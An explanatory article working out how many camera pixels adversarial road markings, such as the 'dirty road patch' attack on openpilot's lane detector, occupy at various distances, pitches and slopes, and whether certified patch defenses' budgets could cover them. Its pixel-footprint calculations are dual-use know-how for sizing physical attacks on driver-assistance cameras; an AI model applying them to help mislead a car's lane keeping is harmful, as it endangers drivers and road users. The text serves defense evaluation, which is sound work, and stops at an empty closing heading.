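# How large adversarial road markings appear to a car's camera, and which of them certified patch defenses can cover

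## What is compared when a road marking is set against a patch certificate?

An adversarial road marking is a patch or sticker that an attacker lays on the road so that a car's driver-assistance system misreads the lane. A certified patch defense is a way of running an image-recognition model with a mathematical guarantee against patches that are small enough. Whether such a guarantee could cover a given road marking depends first on the marking's size, which attack papers give in metres of road and defense papers give as a percentage of an image. Converting between the two requires knowing the camera's height above the road and deciding which image the percentage refers to.

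### Lane detection and the markings that mislead it

Many production cars can keep themselves centred in a lane. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual design. A neural network finds the lane lines in the front camera's image, a controller calculates the steering angle that would keep the car midway between them, and the car turns its wheels towards that angle by a limited amount at a time. The attack targets openpilot, open-source software from comma.ai that runs on a dashcam. Its lane detector processes 20 frames a second. For each frame, it outputs the left line, the right line and a predicted driving path, each as 192 points at one-metre intervals ahead of the car.

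An adversarial patch is a pattern, usually found by numerical optimization, that changes a network's output when it appears in the image. It covers only a bounded region of the image, but the attacker can change the pixels in that region by any amount. The dirty road patch of Sato and colleagues is several metres wide and tens of metres long. It imitates a stained asphalt repair, and the attackers redraw the original lane lines on top of it so that the lane looks normal to a human driver. Researchers at Tencent had earlier used small white stickers to make Tesla's Autopilot follow a lane line that did not exist.

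The openpilot software lets the steering angle change by at most 0.25° every 10 milliseconds, and Sato and colleagues calculate that a single misread frame at 45 mph can push the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres. The marking therefore has to mislead the detector over a run of frames as the car drives towards it. Its size in the image changes from frame to frame, so any figure for its share of the image should be given with the distance between the car and the marking.

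### What a certificate guarantees

The relevant certificates come from work on semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class such as "road", "car" or "sky" to every pixel of an image. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) presented what they believe to be the first certified patch defenses for this task in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*. They write *A(x, p, l)* for the clean image *x* with a patch of content *p* pasted at location *l*. The certificate covers every possible content at every possible location, for a rectangular patch of fixed height and width in pixels.

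A certificate assumes a limit on the patch's size but nothing about how the attacker designed the pattern. A defense without a certificate has only been shown to withstand the attacks that people have tried. The largest patch for which a certificate holds is called the patch budget. The main results of Yatsura and colleagues are for patches that cover 1% and 0.5% of the image.

Certificates come in a strong and a weak form. Certified recovery holds at a given pixel if, writing *f* for the defended model,

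*f(A(x, p, l)) = f(x)* at that pixel, for every *p* and *l* in the set.

The class at that pixel is the same with the patch as without it. Certified detection allows the attacker to change the class, but not unnoticed. Here the defense also computes a verification map, *v*, which has the value 1 or 0 at each pixel, and 0 means an alert. A pixel is certified if every attack in the set either triggers an alert there or leaves the class as it was:

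if *v(A(x, p, l)) = 1* at that pixel, then *f(A(x, p, l)) = f(x)* at that pixel.

With recovery, a car's steering can keep using the output, whereas detection only flags part of the output as suspect, so the car needs another way to proceed, such as handing control to the driver. Alerts can also occur when there is no patch, and Yatsura and colleagues report the fraction of pixels with such alerts as the false alert ratio.

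Both definitions compare the attacked output with *f(x)*, the model's output on the clean image, so a certificate covers an incorrect output just as it covers a correct one. It also applies to each pixel separately, so a defense may certify one part of an image and not another. A segmentation certificate would not transfer directly to openpilot, whose detector outputs the coordinates of lines rather than a class for each pixel, but it would suit a lane detector that labels the pixels belonging to lane lines. The marking's size has to be checked first, because the guarantee does not apply to a marking that exceeds the budget, however good the model is.

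### The camera terms

The focal length in pixels, written *f* in the camera formulas from here on, converts an angle at the camera into a distance in the image. An object *W* metres wide and *D* metres straight ahead is *f × W / D* pixels wide in the image. With a focal length of 910 px, one metre of lane width spans 91 px at 10 m and 45.5 px at 20 m (both calculated).

The mounting height is the height of the lens above the road. A low camera views the road at a shallow angle, so a marking fills only a few image rows. Raising the camera makes the marking span more rows. Pitch is the angle at which the camera points above or below the plane of the road. The horizon row is the image row that a flat road approaches at great distance. Everything painted or glued on a flat road appears below that row, and changing the pitch moves the row up or down in the image.

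### The reference camera

All worked examples use the same geometry, called the reference camera, which is based on the openpilot dashcam with an assumed height of 1.22 m. The full frame is the whole picture from the camera, and the model input is the smaller picture that the lane detector receives.

| | Full frame | Model input |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1164 × 874 px | 512 × 256 px |
| Number of pixels | 1,017,336 | 131,072 |
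| Focal length | 910 px | 910 px |
| Horizon row, level camera | 437 (calculated) | 47.6 |
| Horizontal field of view (calculated) | 65° | 31° |
| Nearest visible road, level camera (calculated) | 2.5 m | 5.3 m |

The horizon row of the full frame is based on the assumption that the camera's optical axis passes through the middle of the image. The figures for the nearest visible road don't account for any road hidden by the car's hood.

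The evidence is stronger for the frame size than for the focal length. comma.ai's *calib challenge*, a public programming exercise with dashcam video, gives entrants an estimated focal length of 910 px. The frame size in the table matches a script that comma.ai's founder, George Hotz, wrote for the EON, the company's dashcam at the time. The script, *Receiver for EON camera* (geohot, 2018), decodes the video into rows of 1216 px, keeps the first 1164 px of each and displays a picture of 1164 × 874.

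The camera height of 1.22 m is an assumption. *A Commute in Data* (Schäfer, Santana and colleagues, 2018) describes comma2k19, the more than 33 hours of Californian driving from which Sato and colleagues took their test scenes. It gives the EON's image sensor, a Sony IMX298, and the frame rate, 20 frames a second, but not the frame size or mounting height. The recordings also come from two cars, a Honda Civic and a Toyota RAV4, and the camera may not have been at the same height in both. An error in the assumed height would have a limited effect. For a level camera and a marking wholly in view, the area of the pixel footprint (the region of the image that the marking occupies) is proportional to the camera height, so a camera 10% higher gives a footprint 10% larger (calculated).

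The main attack targeted openpilot v0.7.0, released in December 2019. Sato and colleagues report that its lane detector received images of 512 × 256 px, the size in the table, but they do not report the focal length or horizon row. The values for these, 910 and 47.6, come from openpilot's later published code, and using them for v0.7.0 assumes that comma.ai left this geometry unchanged. The image size, at least, stayed the same, since Chen, Tang and colleagues (2022) found it in the openpilot model they analyzed in *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device*.

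Newer hardware has more than one road view. The shop page for comma.ai's current device, *comma four*, lists two cameras for an all-round view and a narrow one for distant objects. The openpilot code contains a second, wider input, also of 512 × 256 px, with the horizon at row 151.8 and a focal length of 455 px, half the 910 px of the reference model input. A marking wholly in view is therefore half as wide and half as tall in the wider input, and covers a quarter of the pixels (calculated). Results for the reference camera apply to a newer device only where its input keeps the focal length of 910 px.

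### A percentage of which image?

Sato and colleagues explain that lane detectors usually crop the frame to a region of interest around the road surface because this improves their accuracy. In openpilot, the crop also corrects for how each owner has mounted the dashcam on the windshield. According to Chen and colleagues, the driver follows a long, straight road at a steady speed after installation while the software estimates the camera's orientation, which it keeps refining on later drives. The software then warps every frame to look like the picture from a standard "virtual camera", discarding most of the outer image.

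For a reference camera that points exactly level and straight ahead, the warp reduces to a plain crop. The model input is the part of the full frame between columns 326 and 838 and between rows 389 and 645 (calculated). The focal length is the same in both images, so the warp doesn't change the scale. A marking inside the crop therefore covers the same number of pixels in both images, but it takes up a smaller share of the full frame, which has 7.8 times as many pixels.

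A marking with a footprint of 5,000 px fills 0.49% of the full frame and 3.8% of the model input (calculated). It therefore takes up about half of a 1% patch budget in the full frame, but almost four times that budget in the model input. A 1% budget allows a square with sides of about 101 px in the full frame and about 36 px in the model input. The factor of 7.8 between the marking's two shares is an upper limit, because a marking that extends beyond the crop loses pixels in the model input. This happens to any marking on the strip of road between 2.5 m and 5.3 m from the camera, which appears only in the full frame.

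A defense that blanks out parts of the image does not gain a larger budget by working on the full frame before the software crops it. If it blanks out a square of 1% of the full frame, and that square falls inside the crop, the lane detector loses 7.8% of its input. The other 87% of the frame can't help, because the crop has removed it. In the experiments of Yatsura and colleagues, the percentage refers to the image that the defense masks and passes to the segmentation model. A road marking's share of the model input is therefore the figure to compare with the certificate, and its share of the full frame is useful mainly for checking claims that leave the image unspecified.

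Other processing steps matter less. Before the network runs, openpilot separates brightness from colour and rearranges the 512 × 256 picture into six layers of 256 × 128 values. This rearrangement does not change the marking's share of the picture. The version that Chen and colleagues studied then joins two consecutive frames into one input, whereas v0.7.0 took a single frame and 512 numbers carried over from the previous frame.

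The crop, however, varies from one lane detector to another. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022) applies detectors trained on TuSimple, another collection of road images, to frames from comma2k19. It keeps only the central part of each comma2k19 frame, so that the proportion of sky to ground and the width of the lane in the picture resemble those in TuSimple. The same marking, filmed by the same camera, would therefore fill a different share of the image for these detectors than for openpilot.

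Another candidate is the bird's-eye view, which re-projects the camera image as if seen from above, so that equal areas of road cover equal numbers of pixels. Sato and colleagues design their patches in this view, with a fixed number of pixels per metre, then project them back into the driver's perspective. If a bird's-eye image always showed the same area of road, a patch wholly in view would fill the same share of the image at every distance. However, the openpilot detector receives the perspective image, where the patch's share grows as the car approaches.

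## How does distance change the number of pixels a marking covers?

On a flat road, the number of pixels a small marking covers is inversely proportional to the cube of its distance from the camera. Its width in the image falls as 1/distance, and its height in the image falls as 1/distance² because the camera also views more distant road at a shallower angle. Both relationships follow from similar triangles.

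### From a point on the road to a pixel

This calculation is for a flat road and a level camera at height *h*. Tilting the camera or sloping the road changes the result. A point on the road lies *Z* metres ahead of the lens, *X* metres to the side and *h* metres below it. In the pinhole model, light from that point travels in a straight line through the centre of the lens.

Viewed from the side, the ray is the long side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are *Z* and *h*. Inside the camera, the same ray forms a smaller triangle of the same shape. Its sides are the focal length *f* and the distance *y* between the point's image and the horizon row. The two triangles have the same proportions, so *y / f = h / Z*. Viewed from above, the same reasoning gives *x / f = X / Z*. The road point therefore appears at

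*y = f h / Z* rows below the horizon row, and

*x = f X / Z* columns from the centre of the image.

*Camera Modeling and Calibration*, a chapter of an online computer-vision textbook from MIT, derives the same equations with matrices. For a level camera, a point at height *Y* above the ground appears at *f (Y − h) / Z* relative to the horizon, so a point on the road, where *Y* is zero, appears at *−f h / Z*.

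The reference camera has a focal length *f* of 910 pixels and a height *h* of 1.22 m, so *f h* is about 1,110. A road point 20 m ahead and 1.8 m to the right appears 55.5 rows below the horizon and 82 columns right of the centre. In the model input, the point is at row 103, column 338. These positions are all calculated.

The chapter *Single-view Geometry* points out that in a level photograph, the top of an object standing on the ground reaches the horizon row if the object is as tall as the camera is high. The number of rows between a road point and the horizon, which the row formula gives, is therefore the apparent height of a 1.22 m post standing at that point. A more distant post looks shorter, so its foot is closer to the horizon in the image.

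### The inverse-cube law

Another textbook chapter, *Pinhole Image Formation and linear perspective*, explains that a marking *W* metres wide at distance *Z* spans *f W / Z* columns, so doubling the distance halves the number of columns.

Its length along the road behaves differently. Suppose the marking starts at distance *Z* and is *L* metres long. The number of rows it spans is the difference between the rows of its two ends:

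*f h / Z − f h / (Z + L) = f h L / (Z (Z + L))*

When *L* is small compared with *Z*, this is close to *f h L / Z²*. Multiplying the rows by the columns, and writing *A* for the marking's area *W × L* in square metres, gives the pixel footprint of a small marking:

*footprint ≈ f² h A / Z³*

Doubling the distance to a small marking cuts its footprint to an eighth. An upright sign facing the camera shrinks more slowly. Its height and width both fall as *1 / Z*, so its footprint is *f² A / Z²*, and at twice the distance it still covers a quarter as many pixels.

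The figures below are all calculated for the reference camera, with the whole marking or sign in view and *Z* as the distance to its middle.

| Distance | Rows below the horizon | Columns per metre of width | Rows per metre of road length | 1 m² of road | 1 m² upright sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m | 159 | 130 | 22.7 | 2,945 px | 16,900 px |
| 10 m | 111 | 91 | 11.1 | 1,010 px | 8,281 px |
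| 20 m | 56 | 45.5 | 2.8 | 126 px | 2,070 px |
| 40 m | 28 | 22.8 | 0.7 | 16 px | 518 px |
| 80 m | 14 | 11.4 | 0.17 | 2 px | 129 px |

The road formula divided by the sign formula is *h / Z*, the camera's height over the distance. For a camera 1.2 m high, a square metre of road therefore covers 12% as many pixels as an upright square metre at 10 m, and 3% as many at 40 m. Raising the camera increases the number of pixels the road marking covers but doesn't affect the sign.

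The inverse-cube law is an approximation, and its accuracy depends on whether distance is measured to the marking's centre or its near edge. A one-metre square centred 10 m away covers 1,015 px by the exact formula, within 1% of the 1,010 px in the table. If the near-edge distance, *D*, is 10 m instead, the square's centre is 10.5 m away and the square covers 877 px by the exact formula, 13% less than the table's figure.

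### The footprint of a long rectangle

For a marking many metres long, no single distance will do. The exact footprint comes from cutting the marking into thin strips across the road. A strip at distance *Z* with a length of *dZ* covers *f² h W dZ / Z³* pixels. Adding up the strips from the near end, *Z₁*, to the far end, *Z₂*, gives

*footprint = (f² h W / 2) × (1/Z₁² − 1/Z₂²)*

Plane geometry confirms the formula. A pinhole camera keeps straight lines straight, and the rectangle's two long sides, which are parallel on the road, converge in the image towards a point on the horizon. The footprint is therefore a trapezoid. Its lower edge is *f W / Z₁* columns wide, its upper edge is *f W / Z₂* columns wide, and its height is *f h (1/Z₁ − 1/Z₂)* rows. Multiplying the average of the two widths by the height gives the same formula.

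For example, a strip of road 1 m wide that runs from 10 m to 20 m from the reference camera appears as a trapezoid 55.5 rows high. Its lower edge is 91 px wide and its upper edge 45.5 px, averaging 68.25 px. The trapezoid's area and the formula both give 3,789 px (calculated). Treating the strip as a small marking at its midpoint, 15 m away, would give only 2,993 px, about a fifth too few.

The near half of the strip, from 10 m to 15 m, supplies 74% of those pixels. Tripling the strip's length, so that it ran to 40 m, would enlarge the footprint by only a quarter, to 4,736 px. A strip that ran to the horizon would cover no more than 5,051 px (all calculated). In general, a strip that extends from *D* to twice that distance covers three quarters as many pixels as an endless strip with the same near edge.

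It follows that a long marking does not quite obey the inverse-cube law as the car approaches. When the marking is much shorter than its near-edge distance, halving *D* multiplies the footprint by nearly eight. When it is much longer than *D*, the far end hardly counts and the factor falls towards four. The 10 m strip is in between:

| Near-edge distance | Footprint of a strip 1 m × 10 m | Share of the model input |
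|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 17 px | 0.013% |
| 40 m | 114 px | 0.087% |
| 20 m | 702 px | 0.54% |
| 10 m | 3,789 px | 2.9% |

All of these values are calculated. The footprint grows by a factor of 6.9 from the first row to the second, then by 6.2 and finally by 5.4.

Moving a marking sideways across the lane does not change the number of pixels it covers, as long as it stays in view. The trapezoid leans, but its height and the widths of its upper and lower edges stay the same, so the sideways offset *X* does not appear in the footprint formula. At distance *Z*, the model input shows a stretch of road *512 Z / 910* metres wide, which is 3.9 m at 7 m and 5.6 m at 10 m (calculated). If a marking extends beyond this stretch, the formula includes pixels that the lane detector never receives.

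### How much lengthwise detail is left

The camera records a marking's width in finer detail than its length, which a total pixel count does not show. At 40 m, a metre of width spans 23 columns, while a metre of length spans 0.7 of a row, so one pixel covers a piece of road 4.4 cm wide and 1.44 m long. The piece measures 2.2 cm by 36 cm at 20 m, and 0.8 cm by 4.4 cm at 7 m (all calculated). The camera averages whatever lies within each piece into a single colour. An attacker's pattern can therefore have fine detail across the road that still reaches the lane detector from far away, but any variation along the road has to be coarse.

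For the reference camera, a metre of road length covers one row at 33 m. With the camera level, the model input has 208 rows below the horizon. The lower half shows the road between 5.3 m and 10.7 m from the camera, and the upper half shows the road beyond that, with only 28 rows for everything past 40 m (calculated).

At long range, the calculated footprint also understates how many pixels a marking affects. The square metre at 80 m is 11.4 columns wide and 0.17 of a row tall, which gives a footprint of 2 px. However, it slightly tints between 12 and 26 whole pixels, depending on how it falls across the pixel boundaries. A patch certificate counts every pixel that the attacker can change, even slightly, so the relevant number is 26. The difference is harmless here because 26 px is 0.02% of the model input.

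### Why resolution drops out of the percentage

A marking covers more pixels in a higher-resolution image, but its share of the image stays the same. According to *Camera Modeling and Calibration*, the focal length in pixels, *f*, equals the lens's physical focal length times the image width in pixels, divided by the physical width of the sensor. Doubling the number of pixels in each direction therefore doubles *f*. The marking's footprint is proportional to *f²*, so it grows fourfold, as does the total number of pixels.

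The percentage of the image that a given marking fills at a given distance depends on the camera's field of view and mounting height. To exactly fill the model input, a wall facing the camera from 10 m away would have to be 5.63 m wide and 2.81 m high, an area of 15.8 m². The size of this wall depends only on the distance and the field of view. An upright square metre at the same distance would fill 6.3% of the image, and a square metre of road would fill *h / Z* times as much, which is 0.77%. In the full frame, the wall would measure 12.8 m by 9.6 m and the same piece of road would fill 0.10% (all calculated).

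Shrinking a frame to fit a network's input doesn't change the share of the image that each marking covers. Cropping does, because it narrows the field of view. *Pinhole Image Formation and linear perspective* shows that this is geometrically the same as using a longer lens.

A small percentage error in the focal length roughly doubles in the footprint, because the footprint depends on *f²*. *Camera Modeling and Calibration* reports a focal length of 3,103 px for one phone camera, measured by photographing a chessboard of known size, while the manufacturer's specifications implied 3,024 px. This 2.6% difference would change a footprint by about 5% (calculated). In a separate test, the paper used distances measured in an office and twelve points in a photograph to calculate the phone's position. The calculated height was 171.8 cm, compared with the paper's rough estimate of 170 cm. This test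 used only one indoor photograph, but it suggests that the pinhole equations are accurate enough for comparisons in which footprints vary by factors of ten. The equations leave out lens distortion, which bends straight lines and would slightly alter a footprint near the edge of the full frame.

### The bird's-eye view

The projection also works in reverse, provided that the road is flat. If a pixel lies *y* rows below the horizon and *x* columns from the centre, it shows the road point at

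*Z = f h / y* and *X = x h / y*.

A bird's-eye view applies this to the whole road surface. *GenMapping* (2024), which builds road maps from such views, describes the usual procedure. The software divides the ground into a grid of small cells, calculates where each cell would appear in the camera image if the surface were at an assumed height, and copies the value there. *Real time Detection of Lane Markers in Urban Streets* (2014) does this before looking for lane lines, because lines that converge in the camera image become parallel when seen from above. The conversion requires the camera's focal length, optical centre, height, pitch and sideways rotation.

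*Real time vehicle distance estimation using single view geometry* (Ali, 2020) calculates one of those inputs, the camera height, from the horizon and a known lane width. The focal length cancels out of the formulas above, so a lane *W* metres wide spans *W y / h* columns at *y* rows below the horizon, where *h* is the camera height. If a 3.6 m lane spans 295 columns at 100 rows below the horizon, the camera is 1.22 m above the road (calculated). If the true lane width is known, the same calculation on frames from comma2k19, the driving recordings used in the dirty-road-patch tests, could replace the reference camera's assumed height with a measured one.

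A bird's-eye view can't restore detail that the camera did not record. At 10 px per metre, the 1 m × 10 m strip takes up 1,000 px in the bird's-eye image at every distance, although the camera recorded 3,789 px of it from 10 m away and only 114 px from 40 m (calculated). The software has to stretch the distant part to fill the grid, which blurs it. *The Right (Angled) Perspective* (Bruls, Porav and colleagues, 2018) describes this blur and presents a neural network trained to generate a sharper view. Such a network has to fill in the missing detail from what it learned in training.

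Positions also become less certain with distance. An error of one pixel row shifts the calculated road point by *Z² / (f h)* metres, which is 4 cm at 7 m, 36 cm at 20 m and 1.44 m at 40 m (calculated). Szulc and Iwanowski (2026) find in *Analytical Modeling and Correction of Distance Error in Homography-Based Ground-Plane Mapping* that the distance error also grows roughly with the square of the distance when a person marks the matching regions of image and ground slightly wrongly during set-up.

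Sato and colleagues use the bird's-eye view to keep a simulated patch fixed to one spot on the road while the car moves. They convert every frame of a recorded drive into a view from above and mark the patch area by hand, following the width and shape of the lane. They use the recording to calculate how many pixels in this view span a metre, then move the patch by the number of pixels that matches the distance the car advances between frames.

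A successful attack also steers the car off course, which changes the stretch of road its camera films. Sato and colleagues calculate the car's new position with a simple model of its motion, then shift and rotate the view from above to match. Their example moves the car 1 m and turns it by 10°. This leaves gaps at the edges of the frame, but the region that the lane detector uses remains complete. When they convert the image back to the driver's perspective, the far part of the patch loses detail, as it would on a real road.

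The number of pixels the patch covers also affects how the attackers optimize its pattern. For each frame, they calculate gradients, which show how changing the patch's pixels in the model input would bend the detected lane, and project them into the view from above. They then average the gradients over all frames, weighting each frame by the area the patch covers in the model input, so frames filmed close to the patch influence the printed pattern most. For a marking the size of the 10 m strip, a frame with the near edge 10 m away would count 5.4 times as much as one from 20 m, and 33 times as much as one from 40 m (calculated).

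## What do camera pitch and road slope change?

Tilting the camera up or down moves a marking's footprint in the image but barely changes its size. A slope that begins ahead of the car does change the size, because the camera views the sloping stretch of road at a steeper or shallower angle. A patch certificate covers every location in the image, so a footprint within the budget stays within it after shifting by some rows, but may exceed it if the footprint grows.

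### The projection for a tilted camera

Suppose the camera points down by an angle *t* while the lens stays *h* metres above a flat road. A negative *t* means that it points up. A road point *Z* metres ahead then has a depth, measured along the direction in which the camera points, of

*depth = Z cos t + h sin t*

The point also lies *h cos t − Z sin t* metres below the camera's axis, the line through the middle of the lens in that direction. Similar triangles again give its place in the image:

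*f (h cos t − Z sin t) / (Z cos t + h sin t)* rows below the axis.

For very distant road, this approaches *−f tan t*. The horizon row therefore moves up by *f tan t* rows when the camera points down, and moves down by the same amount when the camera points up. Measured from the new horizon row, the road point appears at

*f h / (cos t × (Z cos t + h sin t))* rows below the horizon.

The rate at which this changes with *Z* is the number of rows per metre of road length, which works out as *f h / depth²*. A metre of width spans *f / depth* columns. Multiplying the two by the marking's area *A* gives the pixel footprint of a small marking:

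*footprint ≈ f² h A / (Z cos t + h sin t)³*

When *t* is zero, this is the inverse-cube law for a level camera. For small angles, cos *t* is close to 1 and *h* sin *t* is a few centimetres, so the depth is almost equal to *Z*.

Tilting the camera turns it about the lens, so the marking still spans the same angle as seen from there. Its size in pixels changes slightly because the image plane is flat. A pixel far from the camera's axis covers a slightly narrower angle than one near it, so the marking takes up a few more pixels towards the edge of the picture.

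The figures below are calculated for the reference camera, with the crop fixed relative to the camera. The last two columns give the change in a small marking's footprint compared with a level camera.

| Camera pitch | Horizon row in model input | Nearest visible road in model input | Footprint at 7 m | Footprint at 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5° up | 71.4 | 6.1 m | +1.5% | +0.3% |
| 1° up | 63.5 | 5.8 m | +1.0% | +0.2% |
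| Level | 47.6 | 5.3 m | 0 | 0 |
| 1° down | 31.7 | 4.9 m | −0.9% | −0.1% |
| 5° down | above the image | 3.8 m | −3.3% | +0.3% |

One degree of pitch moves the horizon by 16 rows, or 6% of the model input's height, but changes the marking's footprint at 7 m by only about 1%. Pointing the camera 5° up would enlarge the footprint by 5.9% at 7 m and by 2.0% at 40 m. But at that pitch, the nearest road in the model input is 8.8 m away, so a marking at 7 m would appear only in the full frame. All of these figures are calculated.

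### Markings that run out of the picture

Pitch has a larger effect on a marking that extends below the bottom edge of the crop. If a strip 1 m wide runs from 10 m ahead of the car to beneath it, the model input from a level camera shows the part between 5.3 m and 10 m, which covers 12,750 px, or 9.7% of the image. Pointing the camera 1° down brings another 40 cm of road into view, and the strip then covers 15,580 px, or 11.9%. Pointing it 1° up reduces the coverage to 10,110 px, or 7.7%. All of these figures are calculated.

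The change is about a fifth in either direction. It comes from the closest visible road, where each square metre covers the most pixels. A patch tens of metres long occupies this part of the road for much of the time that the car is driving towards and over it. A marking on a flat road can cover at most the area below the horizon row, which is 81% of the model input with a level camera, 88% with the camera tilted 1° down and 75% with it tilted 1° up (calculated).

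### Distances calculated from an image row

Pitch also changes which piece of road a given image row shows. *Monocular Localization with Semantics Map for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which uses road markings to work out where a car is, gives the corrected conversion from row to distance. If *a* is the angle between the camera's axis and the line of sight to the road point, then

*Z = h (1 − tan a tan t) / (tan a + tan t)*

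*Monocular Localization with Semantics Map for Autonomous Vehicles* assumes a constant camera height and obtains the changing angles from motion sensors in the car.

Software that treats the camera as level when it has tilted by half a degree would place road points as follows (calculated):

| True distance | Apparent distance, camera 0.5° up | Apparent distance, camera 0.5° down |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m | 6.7 m | 7.4 m |
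| 10 m | 9.3 m | 10.8 m |
| 20 m | 17.5 m | 23.4 m |
| 40 m | 31.1 m | 56.0 m |
| 80 m | 51 m | 187 m |

When the camera dips, the error is about 5% at 7 m but 40% at 40 m. Distant road appears close to the horizon in the image, so a shift of 8 rows is a large part of the gap between them. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues that found errors above 10% even at moderate pitch angles, which is consistent with the values for 20 m.

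These errors matter when someone estimates a marking's distance from its image row and then calculates its footprint from that distance. They do not change the marking's real footprint. A marking at 40 m that seems to be at 56 m would have a predicted footprint 2.8 times too small (calculated). A defense that sized its masks to the expected footprint at each row would need a margin for this error.

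Changes in the angle between camera and road also distort bird's-eye views. *Towards Accurate Ground Plane Normal Estimation from Ego-Motion* (2022) compares views made with a fixed calibration against views adjusted for the changing angle. Road edges are closer to parallel in the adjusted views. The method estimates the angle from the camera's own motion, and its estimates were less accurate during a sharp right turn.

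### What openpilot's calibration removes

The openpilot software can find the angle at which an owner has mounted the dashcam because a car on a straight road moves almost exactly in the direction it points. *Discussion*, a page from an online textbook on automated driving, explains the method. The software uses visual odometry, which calculates the camera's motion from how the scene shifts between frames. This gives the direction of travel relative to the camera, and the angle between that direction and the camera's axis is the mounting error.

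A camera that points 1° down in a car moving at 20 m/s appears to rise at 0.35 m/s relative to its own axis (calculated). Openpilot uses such readings to obtain the pitch and sideways angle it needs to warp the image to the standard "virtual camera". If the camera points 1° too low, the crop comes from about 16 rows higher in the full frame (calculated), and the formulas for a level camera then apply to the model input.

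Qodo's *Testing Camera-Odometry Calibration Implementation in OpenPilot* reproduces the code comma.ai uses to check this process. The calibrator ignores readings from slow driving and turns, groups the rest into blocks, and counts as calibrated once it has enough of them. In one test, the calibration stays valid after the pitch shifts by 90% of the spread the software allows. A shift of 110% makes the software discard the earlier blocks and restart from the new angle.

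Such averaging works for a mounting angle or a heavy load, which stay the same for a whole drive. A dip that lasts a second would barely change the average, so the warp would probably leave most of the dip's effect in the model input.

The software does not correct for roll, the camera's rotation about its viewing axis. Its calibrator assumes a roll of zero, according to the openpilot documentation for the *selfdrive.locationd package*. Roll slants a patch's footprint without changing its area. A patch 3.6 m wide at 10 m spans 328 columns, and a roll of 1° would put one end about 6 rows higher than the other (calculated).

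According to Tesla's service manual, technicians set the camera's mounting angle by turning an adjustment wrench until the edge of a target appears between two lines in the picture. One full turn changes the camera's pitch by 0.5° to 1.5°, which would shift the reference image by 8 to 24 rows (calculated). NVIDIA's self-calibration compares the direction of travel in the images with the car's known motion, much as openpilot does, but it also estimates roll, which requires the car to make turns.

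### Braking, acceleration and bumps

*Automatic Dynamic Headlamp Leveling utilizing Camera-based Vehicle Pitch Detection* (2025), by three Ford engineers, Lottner, Reiter and Herrmann, gives figures for how far a typical passenger car tilts. Hard braking can push the nose down by up to 1°, and acceleration can lift it by up to about 1.5°. Cargo can also lift it by about 1.5° if the trunk is loaded to the rear axle's limit and all the passenger seats are empty. These are approximate extremes for an example car, not results from the paper's road test.

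The table of camera pitches above covers this range. The footprint of a marking wholly in view changes by at most 1.5% at 7 m, but hard acceleration could move the nearest visible point on the road from 5.3 m to 6.1 m. Extreme pitches are unlikely in the scenario the dirty-road-patch attack targets. Sato and colleagues assume the victim drives at the speed limit with at least 5 to 9 seconds of clear road to the car ahead, so the car has little reason to brake or accelerate. They also report that the attack remains effective from different viewing angles.

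Bumps can tilt a car even at a steady speed. Jahoda and Čech (2025), in *Predicting Road Surface Anomalies by Visual Tracking of a Preceding Vehicle*, drove two cars with cameras over 6 cm speed bumps at about 20 km/h. Their software detects potholes and bumps from the up-and-down motion of the car in front, so it has to subtract the effect of its own camera's tilt. The correction is *f* tan *t*, the same amount that the horizon shifts.

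The height of such a bump gives a rough limit on how far it tilts the car. A car with an assumed wheelbase of 2.7 m tilts up by 1.3° when its front wheels are on a 6 cm bump and its rear wheels are on flat road. This shifts the reference image by 20 rows, and the car tilts the opposite way when the rear wheels cross the bump. The bump also raises the lens by up to 6 cm, which enlarges footprints by up to 5%. These values are all calculated and leave out the suspension, which can reduce or exaggerate the movement.

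Jahoda and Čech's experiments in ordinary traffic indicate that this tilting is large enough to disturb image processing. They collected 157 clips in which the car ahead crossed a bump, pothole or similar fault, and about as many of ordinary road. Correcting for the camera's pitch raised their software's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two kinds of clip) from 63% to 71%. They estimated the pitch from the images, which in their example worked better than using a phone's motion sensor. The sensor measures the rate of rotation, and adding up its readings makes the estimated angle drift. A lane detector could use a similar correction to keep the horizon row steady from frame to frame.

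### Slopes ahead of the car

When the car is already on a slope, it tilts with the road, so the slope affects footprints only if it changes the car's tilt relative to the road. Lottner and colleagues found such a change in a road test in the Austrian Alps. The extra driving force needed to climb lifts the nose slightly, while braking or using less power on a descent lowers it.

The footprint does change when the slope begins between the car and the marking. Suppose that the road rises by 2% from a point 20 m ahead. If the sloping surface continued backwards in a straight line, it would pass 0.4 m below the road under the car. The camera is therefore 1.62 m above this extended surface, compared with 1.22 m above the level road. Writing *g* for the slope as a fraction, positive uphill, and *S* for the distance to its start, a small marking on the slope has

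*footprint ≈ f² (h + g S) A / Z³*

The term *h + g S* is the camera's effective height over the slope. A 2% rise that begins 20 m ahead increases both this height and the footprint by 33%. A 2% descent from the same point reduces both by 33%, which lowers the effective height to 0.82 m (all calculated). The formula treats the change of slope as a sharp fold, although real roads change gradually.

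Because a marking's footprint shrinks with the cube of its distance, these changes have the same effect as modest errors in distance. A small marking covers as many pixels on the upgrade as it would on a level road if it were 9% closer, and as many on the downgrade as if it were 14% farther away (calculated).

The effect decreases as the car approaches the start of the slope. When the strip 1 m wide and 10 m long lies on a 2% upgrade that begins at its near edge, the camera's effective height from 10 m away is 1.42 m, and the strip fills 3.4% of the model input, compared with 2.9% on level road. On a 2% downgrade it fills 2.4% (calculated). A marking that barely fits a patch budget on level road may therefore exceed it on an upgrade.

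Steeper slopes change a marking's footprint more. A 6% upgrade that starts 20 m ahead doubles it. At a descent of 6.1%, the camera would view the surface exactly edge-on, and a steeper descent would be hidden behind the crest (calculated). A marking just beyond a crest can therefore stay out of view until the car is close.

A slope also causes errors in converting image rows to distance. On the 2% upgrade that begins 20 m ahead, a marking 40 m from the car appears at the row where level road would be 59.5 m away. A footprint predicted from that row would be too small by a factor of 4.4 (calculated), because both the distance and the viewing angle would be wrong.

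### Camera height and lens distortion

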